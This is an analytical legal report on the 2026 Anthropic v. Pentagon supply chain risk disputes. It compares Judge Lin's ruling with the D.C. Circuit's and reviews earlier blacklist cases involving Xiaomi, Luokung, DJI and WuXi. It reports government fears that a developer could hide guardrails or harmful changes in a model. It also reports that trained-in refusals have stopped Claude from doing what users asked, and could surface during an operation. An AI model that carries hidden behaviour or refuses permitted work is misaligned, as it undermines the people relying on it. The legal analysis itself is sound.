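Michael wrote that by insisting on contract terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", which made it a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, and that Amodei knew of no military operation that the restrictions had obstructed. Michael had a point, since a customer that means to keep its promises is bound by them even if nobody can enforce them. But the Pentagon could read the restrictions before signing and could decline to sign.

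Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies asking for an approval role, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any control beyond the usage policy. The two sides may have understood the same remark differently. An executive could see the call as a concession, while an officer would imagine having to make it during an attack. The call would have been necessary only for the two prohibited uses.

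The memorandum's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael went further on 17 March, saying it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In his declaration a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Michael also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but a deployed model does not change.

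That left the possibility that Anthropic would hide something in a future version. By the summer, according to the legal news site Lawfare's summary, the government said it feared undisclosed guardrails that would put the company's private morality into its products. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Michael had also mentioned an audit of the existing software for malicious or accidental changes, but the government did not claim to have found any. The fear of hidden guardrails is still more plausible than the fear of a remote shutdown, because Anthropic openly trains values and refusals into Claude, a fact to which the D.C. Circuit majority gave considerable weight.

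Michael also objected to Anthropic's publicity, writing that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and was using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic answered that it had a constitutional right to speak about AI safety. Officials had been talking to the press too, and Amodei had complained about their statements in his emails to Michael.

In his 17 March declaration, Michael also cited a leaked message Amodei had sent to Anthropic staff on 27 February. In it, Amodei called the safeguards in the Pentagon's new agreement with OpenAI, a rival developer, "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying. He later apologised, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (2026). But according to the government's index, the article that revealed the message is dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the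 designations, and nothing in the file suggests Hegseth knew of the message earlier.

Michael's last reason was that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a real operation. Michael wrote that this had created "material doubts" about whether the company would shut its software off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designations that he did not object to the use.

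The file does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the episode as a genuine dispute over whether Anthropic's restrictions applied, which left the Pentagon unsure of its software. But Michael had written that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, and he identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop it. A customer might reasonably want clearer terms after such a conversation, but it is weak evidence that the company would sabotage a model.

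### What officials did next

On 2 March, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government argued that these continuing talks showed the dispute was about contract terms, not Anthropic's public statements. Its lawyers weakened this argument by also saying that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If Michael believed that, a signed contract would have given him little protection. He may have thought that a company willing to give way on the terms would be loyal in other respects, but he did not explain this in the email. Lin concluded that officials were pursuing a deal and a public punishment at the same time.

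On 26 March she temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Section 3252 designation. The Section 4713 designation remained in force, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. By then parts of the government were interested in Anthropic's new model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using Mythos in defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials from several agencies and later gave government partners access. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April.

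Around the same time, according to press reports that Anthropic gave the California court, the White House budget office started preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it. The NSA, which gathers foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, is part of the Pentagon. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

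In June the Commerce Department imposed its own restriction, ordering Anthropic to get US approval before letting foreign nationals use its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 2026). Officials were worried about jailbreaks, but Curi also reported that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had worsened the clash with the administration.

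Days after the order, Trump met Amodei at a G7 summit. In an interview made public on 19 June, he said that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", and he hinted that he might ease the restrictions. Anthropic's Tom Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The Pentagon did not change its position. Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider the Section 4713 designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

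Lin had already struck down the Section 3252 designation when Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in an interview on 1 September. Two days later, Michael posted that Anthropic was a designated supply chain risk. He was still correct, because the other designation remained in effect. The D.C. Circuit upheld it later that month.

It is harder to establish which agencies use Claude now. Lin's final ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order but does not require them to use Claude. The April press reports she cited name only NASA and the NSA as Mythos users, and either could have stopped since. The Pentagon's position is also unclear. The government told Lin before her August ruling that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, but a November summary of the D.C. Circuit case states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. The Pentagon's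 chief information officer had allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which would have ended on 1 September.

### Which verdicts contradict each other?

Several of the apparent conflicts over Anthropic are not true contradictions, because the judgments concerned different questions, products or uses, or were based on different evidence.

| Verdicts | What differed | A true contradiction? |
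|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance, then designation | The question, and some of the evidence | Only if the two restrictions were themselves the danger, since they had not changed |
| FedRAMP and Pentagon cloud approvals, then designation | The question: security of the service, then conduct of the supplier | No |
| Civilian agencies' adoption of Claude, then its removal | The agencies obeyed an order and made no new assessment | No |
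| Hegseth's two threats on 24 February | Nothing | Yes, if he feared sabotage |
| Designation on 3 March, Michael's email on 4 March | Nothing of substance | Yes, if the Pentagon feared sabotage |
| Designation, and the NSA's reported use of Mythos | The model, and perhaps the use | Probably |
| Designation, and NASA's reported use of Mythos | The agency, the model and the use | No |
| Designation, and Commerce's June order | The question: misuse by outsiders, not tampering by Anthropic | No |
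| Trump's statements in February and June | Nearly four months of further evidence | No, he changed his mind |
| Hegseth's refusal to reconsider on 3 June, Trump's statement of 19 June | Two weeks, and the exact question | Very nearly |

The explanation for 24 February depends on what Hegseth feared. A supplier can be both indispensable and difficult, so an official who only disliked Anthropic's terms could consistently threaten either to compel the company or to drop it. But he would not have needed a designation, because the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic. An official who feared sabotage would have good reason to designate the company, but would be unlikely to want to force it to provide a model for military use. The government needed the fear of sabotage to justify the designation, but that fear makes the threat to compel Anthropic, and Michael's email, hard to explain.

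Little is known about the NSA's use of Mythos. Mythos was newer than the models the Pentagon had been using, but Anthropic said the Section 4713 designation covered all its products that fell within the statute. The NSA may have had an exemption. It may also have kept Mythos away from operational systems and used it only to look for weaknesses in software, where a hidden flaw in the model could do much less harm.

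The Justice Department also read the Section 3252 designation narrowly. Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, in Wiley Connect, lists the assurances the department gave the California court. A contractor could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. It could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon prohibited this by some other means. This follows from the statute's limits and does not mean that anyone at the Pentagon thought such use wise. But if Anthropic had hidden something harmful in Claude, the code Claude wrote would be an obvious way for it to reach those systems.

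Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth came closest to contradicting each other directly. To exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, Hegseth had to find that doing so was necessary to protect national security, and he stood by that finding on 3 June. Sixteen days later, Trump's view that the company was no threat became public. They were addressing slightly different questions, since Trump was speaking to a journalist about the company in general and Hegseth was deciding what the Pentagon could safely buy. But Trump could have told Hegseth to withdraw the designation, and it was still in force in September.

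## Why did two federal courts disagree about Anthropic?

Hegseth signed two determinations against Anthropic on 3 March 2026, and federal law sent the challenges to different courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under Section 3252. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under Section 4713 by two votes to one. The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, which explains some of the disagreement, but not why the judges also differed over Hegseth's motives and whether he should have warned the company first.

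### The spring orders

Both courts first had to decide whether to suspend Hegseth's measures while the lawsuits continued. Lin suspended them on 26 March. Her order (Lin, 2026) restored the situation on 27 February, before Trump and Hegseth published their posts, but left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers by lawful means. She delayed the order for seven days. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, but did not seek an emergency stay there.

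The D.C. Circuit was far more sympathetic to the Pentagon than the other court was, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict.

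An order like the one in April depends heavily on who would suffer more from waiting, so it is a poor guide to how a judge will eventually vote. Henderson took part in that order, but Axios reported that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, and she dissented in September.

In June Anthropic filed a second petition, against Hegseth's 3 June refusal to reconsider the designation. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) described this petition as protective, a precaution in case the original did not cover the later decision. The D.C. Circuit joined the two cases, so its September ruling covered events up to three months after the original designation.

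### The rulings side by side

| Issue | Lin, on Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of supply chain risk | Covert or hostile acts against a system, which do not include open insistence on contract terms | Any manipulation of a product that could deny the Pentagon its functions |
| Motive | Relevant, and the file gave no reason to expect sabotage | Irrelevant |
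| Control over the model | Anthropic has none after deployment, and the Pentagon tests new versions | Anthropic shapes every new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth said none were available but did not examine any | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the exclusion, and the Pentagon's procedural errors were not harmless | Notice afterwards was enough, and any error was harmless |
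| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Deference to officials | Owed, but no substitute for a reason | Owed, and Hegseth had "ample support" |
| Remedy | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Petitions denied, so the exclusion stands |

### What counts as a supply chain risk

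Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions would give it an "operational veto" and so met the definition in Section 3252. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, reading the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She cited a 2010 Senate report that mentioned counterfeit parts and malicious code. She reasoned that the limits Congress placed on the power would be meaningless if a secretary could designate any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

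Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, applied the broader definition in Section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that have sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority considered this manipulation of the product's design so as to deny some of its functions. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as saying they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the definition does not depend on intentions. They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under Section 4713 but not under Section 3252, and to that extent both courts could be right.

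Henderson based her narrower definition on the statute's list of verbs. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it too must mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

The word "maliciously" supports her reading, because requiring malice for an unwanted function would add nothing if every unwelcome limit in a product counted as manipulation whatever the maker's motive. In the majority's favor, the list also includes "extract data" without mentioning malice, and Congress presumably meant the catch-all phrase at the end to add something. The choice of "any person" over "an adversary" helps the majority only a little, since it widens the group of people who can pose a risk but does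 not settle what they have to do.

The majority's reading is too broad. Almost all software has limits set by its maker, such as an accounting program that won't let users alter a closed year. Under this reading, the maker of that program manipulates it to deny a function. Only the other findings required by the statute would then restrain an official, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The majority did not require much to support those findings either. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

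But Henderson's own reading does not clearly cover a supplier that announces it would switch off its product in any war it disapproved of. Most military buyers would call that supplier a supply chain risk, even though it was honest about its plans. A court following Henderson would have to either treat the announced shutdown as sabotage or limit the Pentagon to its ordinary purchasing powers.

The legislative history might resolve the disagreement. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested it had different threats in mind. He accepts that legislative history is not decisive, and some judges give it little weight.

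### The next version of Claude

The two courts were closer on the technical facts than their conclusions suggest. In California, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a deployed model. When Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch", the majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need newer versions, each trained by Anthropic.

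The D.C. Circuit focused on what that training involves. It quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said it makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles", and Amodei, who said it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic says such things to reassure people about its models, but to a judge thinking about weapons, they were evidence that the supplier builds its own views into the product.

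Lin thought the same risk was much smaller because the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it and the government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a harmful change.

The best argument for the Pentagon is about these future versions, and it does not depend on Anthropic being a saboteur. A commander who relies on Claude also depends on whoever trains the next version, and Anthropic openly reserves a say over two uses that may be lawful. Testers can try only a sample of the situations that will arise in a war, and a refusal that first appears during an operation could get people killed even if the developer meant well when training it in. Thayer argued after the August ruling that Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. He agreed with her that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and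 decline its business.

Even if the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach it inside other companies' products. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers did not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit majority was more receptive to the government's argument, and accepted that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

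This is a good argument for keeping Claude out of weapons and the systems that direct them. It is a weaker argument for keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's routine office work, where neither restriction is likely to come up. It also differs from the government's claim in California that Anthropic might secretly poison a model, since a buyer can worry about openly declared restrictions without thinking the supplier is dishonest.

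### Less intrusive measures

Both statutes require a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", so their wording cannot explain why the courts reached opposite results on this point.

Hegseth recited the phrase in his determination and in six identical letters to congressional committees. Michael later declared that the department had considered milder steps but did not say what they were. Lin concluded that Hegseth had paid lip service to the requirement. She thought the omission especially serious because a milder measure was clearly available. The Pentagon could remove Claude through ordinary procurement, and Anthropic had volunteered to help.

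The D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of reviewing the uses of Claude one by one. The judges may have had more information than Lin, since they were also reviewing the June decision, in which Hegseth could have explained himself more fully. Even so, the two rulings imply different duties. Lin expected an official to examine the alternatives before rejecting them, whereas the majority accepted the burden of examining them as a reason to reject them. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for the majority's view, but an official who wanted to act quickly could make the same argument about almost any supplier with many customers.

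### Warning the company first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive a person or company of liberty or property without due process of law, so Anthropic had to show that the designation deprived it of one or the other. Lin applied the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to a reputation counts as a deprivation if the government also takes away a legal right. The government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to be considered for contracts.

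She then decided that a warning would have been useful. Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected. She also saw no urgency, because if the danger lay in future models, the Pentagon could decline to install them while it waited for Anthropic's answer.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards. It considered any breach of the statute's notice rules harmless because Anthropic had since responded to the supporting material and Hegseth had rejected its response. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier one would have helped.

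Some of this difference comes from the facts of each case. The Section 3252 case involved other procedural errors: the wrong official had assessed the risk, and Congress never received the required discussion of milder measures. A letter from Anthropic in April could not have fixed either error. Lin also applied a strict test, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision.

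The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same company, which received no warning of either designation. The disagreement is about urgency, and the Pentagon's position is weak. Hegseth's post allowed the department to keep using Claude for up to six months. A ban on new purchases could be urgent even if removal takes longer, because contractors might otherwise build Claude into more systems. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says Hegseth claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence". A court could not tell from such a sentence what danger was too urgent to wait 30 days.

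Lin, a judge in California, relied largely on the D.C. Circuit's own decisions to reach a conclusion that two Washington judges rejected a month later. Differences between regional precedents therefore do not help to explain the result. In one of the decisions Lin relied on, issued on 18 August in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, the D.C. Circuit had refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

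The majority's reasoning on harmless error is also open to a practical objection. Hegseth publicly called his decision final in his post of 27 February. He may have found it embarrassing to change his mind after that, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of how he would have responded to the same arguments in February.

### Was it retaliation?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still prevail by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

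Lin found that Anthropic had met its burden and the government had not. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and Michael's memorandum cited its statements to the press as one reason for distrust. The two restrictions were two years old, but no official had recorded a concern about trust until the dispute became public. Lin also relied on the government lawyers' statement that the Pentagon would fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have protected Anthropic, and its refusal to sign could not fully explain the government's actions.

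Courts sometimes give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under an approach named after the Supreme Court case *Pickering*, they weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin held that the *Pickering* approach did not apply to measures that went so far beyond ending a contract, and that the government would lose under it anyway. When she asked at the hearing whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

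The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for that advocacy. This distinction is legally respectable. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speech, but also treats Trump's and Hegseth's remarks as close to an admission that what Anthropic said was part of the problem.

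The two courts seem to have considered different speech. The majority contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI. The company had held that view for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it, so the view is unlikely to have caused the government's action. Lin focused on the public argument of early 2026, especially Amodei's statement of 26 February, a day before the posts. On that account, the publicity was new, while the restrictions had existed for years. But Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which of the two prompted the government to act.

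The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both went far beyond what a fear of sabotaged military software could justify, which was evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion. A court could consistently find that officials would never have ordered the broader measures if Anthropic's criticism hadn't angered them, but would have excluded Claude from Pentagon systems anyway.

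That reconciliation works for the posts but not for the Section 3252 designation, which Lin also found retaliatory. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 determination, and both relied on Michael's memorandum. The Section 4713 determination, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, covers more of the Pentagon's systems. It is hard to believe that Hegseth's attitude toward Anthropic's speech changed between signing the two documents.

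Extra evidence does not explain the difference. Lin looked outside the official file, for instance at Michael's friendly email of 4 March, but she said she would have found the government's reasons to be a pretext without that evidence. The material the D.C. Circuit reviewed also included the memorandum's complaints about the press. The courts therefore contradicted each other on retaliation. Lin's argument is more convincing, mainly because the Pentagon put its irritation in writing. The government's best answer is that any customer will mention a supplier's public attacks when explaining why negotiations failed, and that mentioning them does not make them the cause.

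### How far the judges deferred

Both courts said that judges should respect officials' expertise on national security. Lin wrote, quoting a 2010 Supreme Court decision, that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She was willing to defer to a prediction, but she wanted some fact that pointed towards sabotage, and the Pentagon had not supplied one.

The majority required less than Lin, who wanted a reason to think that someone would do something. The majority said the argument over Claude's role in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Under this approach, an official's reasonable doubt about the product can be enough to establish the risk. The courts' choice of standard accounts for much of their disagreement, and the wording of the two statutes only partly dictates that choice.

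The appointing president's party alone is a poor predictor of how these judges ruled. Bloomberg Government noted that President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, who wrote the dissent, was appointed by President George H. W. Bush, also a Republican.

### What is lawful now

Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She also issued a permanent injunction because striking down those measures would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that her temporary injunction had been in force for five months without the government identifying any harm. Anthropic lost one claim because Lin found it had not shown that Trump had no power at all to issue his order.

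The two rulings together leave the following position.

| Action | Lawful? |
|---|---|
| A civilian agency drops Claude because Trump ordered it to | No, if Lin's injunction covers the agency |
| A civilian agency drops Claude because it prefers another product | Yes |
| The Pentagon ends its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means | Yes |
| The Pentagon enforces the Section 3252 designation | No |
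| The Pentagon excludes Claude under Section 4713, including from contractors' work for it | Yes |
| The Pentagon penalises a contractor for unrelated business with Anthropic | No |
| A Pentagon contractor uses Claude for its private customers | Yes |

Contractors may not take full advantage of this. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that keeps using Claude for its private customers must make sure Claude isn't used in its Pentagon work, and some companies will decide that the separation isn't worth the cost.

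### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or all the court's active judges (en banc). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of Section 4713 gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also challenges the rulings on notice, due process and free speech, and complains that an American company has received less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison refers to earlier cases in which the D.C. Circuit required the State Department to notify groups before labeling them as terrorist.

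Former defense secretary Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Before the September ruling, the D.C. Circuit received fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, and only one, Thayer's, supporting the Pentagon.

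The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. Full courts rarely do, but he counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. If Anthropic won because the full court adopted Henderson's definition, the exclusion would be hard to defend. But if the court found fault only with the notice, it could send the matter back to Hegseth and leave the exclusion in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit did for Hesai.

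The Ninth Circuit appeal has been on hold, at both sides' request, to await the D.C. Circuit's ruling. That appeal concerns Lin's temporary injunction from March, which her final judgment in August replaced, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the judgment. It is unclear whether the government has filed one. The Ninth Circuit might not side with Anthropic on retaliation. In another 2026 case, brought by a federal employees' union, it rejected a similar claim because the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied the president's order. Lin distinguished that case, reasoning that Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her, the two appeals courts would disagree about the same official's motives on the same day, and the Supreme Court might well take the case.

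Congress could also settle the main question for future cases. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that a defence bill for the coming year would forbid officials to designate a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill's effect would depend largely on which statute the final text amended, because a change to Section 3252 alone would not affect the power that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

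## How much evidence have courts required before a company is blacklisted?

Several Chinese companies challenged Pentagon blacklists before Anthropic did, and their cases show that American judges expect rather little evidence. A judge does not have to be convinced that a company is dangerous, or even that it probably meets the criteria for listing. But officials have to describe their evidence accurately and explain how it meets the criteria when they make the decision, not later in court. The Pentagon has failed to do this surprisingly often.

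Judges mostly apply two tests from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs court review of most federal agency decisions. A finding of fact needs "substantial evidence", meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept it as adequate. The decision as a whole must not be "arbitrary and capricious", so officials have to consider the important aspects of the problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence. The tests overlap considerably. Neither lets a judge overrule officials for choosing one of two reasonable readings of the evidence, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same company and both win in court.

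### Xiaomi's award

On 14 January 2021, in the last days of President Trump's first term, the Pentagon put the smartphone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The list was a forerunner of the Section 1260H list and was based on a 1998 law that the Pentagon first used in 2020. An executive order barred Americans from buying shares of companies on the list. Within about a month, Xiaomi had lost some $10 billion in market value.

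The Pentagon gave no reasons until Xiaomi sued, when it produced a two-page memorandum. *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes two facts that officials had taken from Xiaomi's annual report. The company planned to invest heavily in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon considered essential to modern military operations. Its founder, Lei Jun, had received the title "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" from a ministry that helps to manage military-civil fusion. The memorandum concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria without explaining how these facts showed it.

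Judge Rudolph Contreras gave little weight to Lei's award or to Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of companies that made infant formula, chilli sauce and barley wine. A local district had nominated Lei, and a committee from several ministries had chosen him. A phone maker that ignored 5G and AI would soon have obsolete products. If such investments were enough, Contreras reasoned, the Pentagon could list any Chinese company whose technology also had military uses, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The government's lawyer conceded that the government could not identify any transfer of technology from Xiaomi to the Chinese state.

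The memorandum also misquoted the law. One of the criteria covered companies "owned or controlled by" an entity affiliated with China's defence industry, but officials had written that a company need only be affiliated with the industry itself. Contreras was willing to treat this as a clerical error. He objected more strongly to the lack of any reasoning connecting the two facts to the conclusion.

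Xiaomi also won on the meaning of "affiliated". The law covered companies affiliated with the Chinese military or a government ministry, and the government argued that a "common purpose" or a close association was enough. Contreras held that one body must effectively control the other, or both must have the same owner. The Pentagon's own regulations used the word in much the same way. Xiaomi's founders controlled the company, so it did not meet this definition.

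On 12 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which suspends a decision while the case continues if the company is likely to win. The government then joined Xiaomi in proposing an order to end the designation, filed on 20 May in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021). The judge made the removal final within days, according to Caixin Global's *US Judge Issues Final Order Removing Xiaomi From China Military Banned List* (2021).

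### Luokung, and a wider definition

The Pentagon had listed Luokung, a Chinese data-processing company, on the same day as Xiaomi. According to the complaint summarised in Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021), the Pentagon got the company's name wrong and corrected it only after Luokung sued. Contreras blocked this designation too, on 5 May, again finding the evidence insufficient. He also rejected a broad reading of "affiliated", which he said "would have almost no limiting principle" and might cover every Chinese government contractor. The law firm Wiley Rein reported the ruling in *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*. Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* records that Luokung dropped its suit in June, after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares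 again.

Hawes and Li (2023) argue in the law review article *Alternate Realities* that the two cases exposed a list drawn up without adequate research. But by their count, only three of the 44 listed companies sued, and the third, Gowin Semiconductor, left the list before any ruling. Companies with weak cases were presumably less likely to sue, so these results are weak evidence about the other 41.

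Xiaomi's argument about control would help much less under Section 1260H. In December 2024 Congress extended the section to companies "affiliated with" the military and certain state bodies. The law now defines this as being "in close formal or informal association", which is close to the meaning Contreras had rejected. The Pentagon would still need evidence of a real association, and an award that a chilli sauce maker also received would probably still not be enough.

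### DJI and substantial evidence

The Pentagon has listed DJI, the Chinese drone maker, repeatedly since October 2022. In January 2025 it relied on a provision covering companies that knowingly receive Chinese government assistance through science and technology programmes started by China's military planning apparatus. A Chinese planning commission had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". Officials cited a news article stating that such centres received tax breaks, cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan and other benefits.

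DJI argued that the article showed only that the company was eligible for the benefits, but on 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit disagreed. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI had received them, because the article referred to benefits that the centres enjoyed, a company would normally use a lower tax rate if it could, and DJI had a long history of obtaining other subsidies. Its lawyers' assertion that it had never received assistance through the scheme was not evidence. A reasonable inference from a news article was enough under the substantial evidence test, though a judge deciding the question afresh might have wanted to see a tax return.

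Xiaomi won under an earlier law that required control or affiliation, and Lei's award proved neither. Section 1260H lets the Pentagon list a company for receiving certain kinds of assistance, and a subsidy counts as assistance. This legal difference explains why the outcomes differed even though the planning commission had recognised 1,636 such centres, about three times the number of entrepreneurs who had received Lei's award.

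DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which it said were technology centres too. The court replied that officials do not have to investigate every similar company before listing one, so a company cannot escape a blacklist just by pointing to a competitor that officials have never considered.

### WuXi and the misread percentage

A week earlier, another company, WuXi AppTec, had won because officials misunderstood their own sources. WuXi does research and manufacturing for drug companies, and the Pentagon listed it in June 2026. The published justification was one sentence long, and WuXi saw the report behind it only after suing.

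In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called the Pentagon's reading of an ownership figure "flat-out wrong". According to the Pentagon's report, a Chinese state aviation company owned 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio held in WuXi stock. WuXi calculated that the fund held about $200,000 of its shares, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

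The other two grounds had a similar flaw. The Pentagon claimed that WuXi had received Chinese government approval for drug studies in partnership with institutions tied to the defence establishment. But its source showed that other organisations had applied for the approvals, and it listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. One applicant was the University of Michigan, and Boasberg observed that if WuXi's more distant role was enough to make it a Chinese military company, Michigan would be one too.

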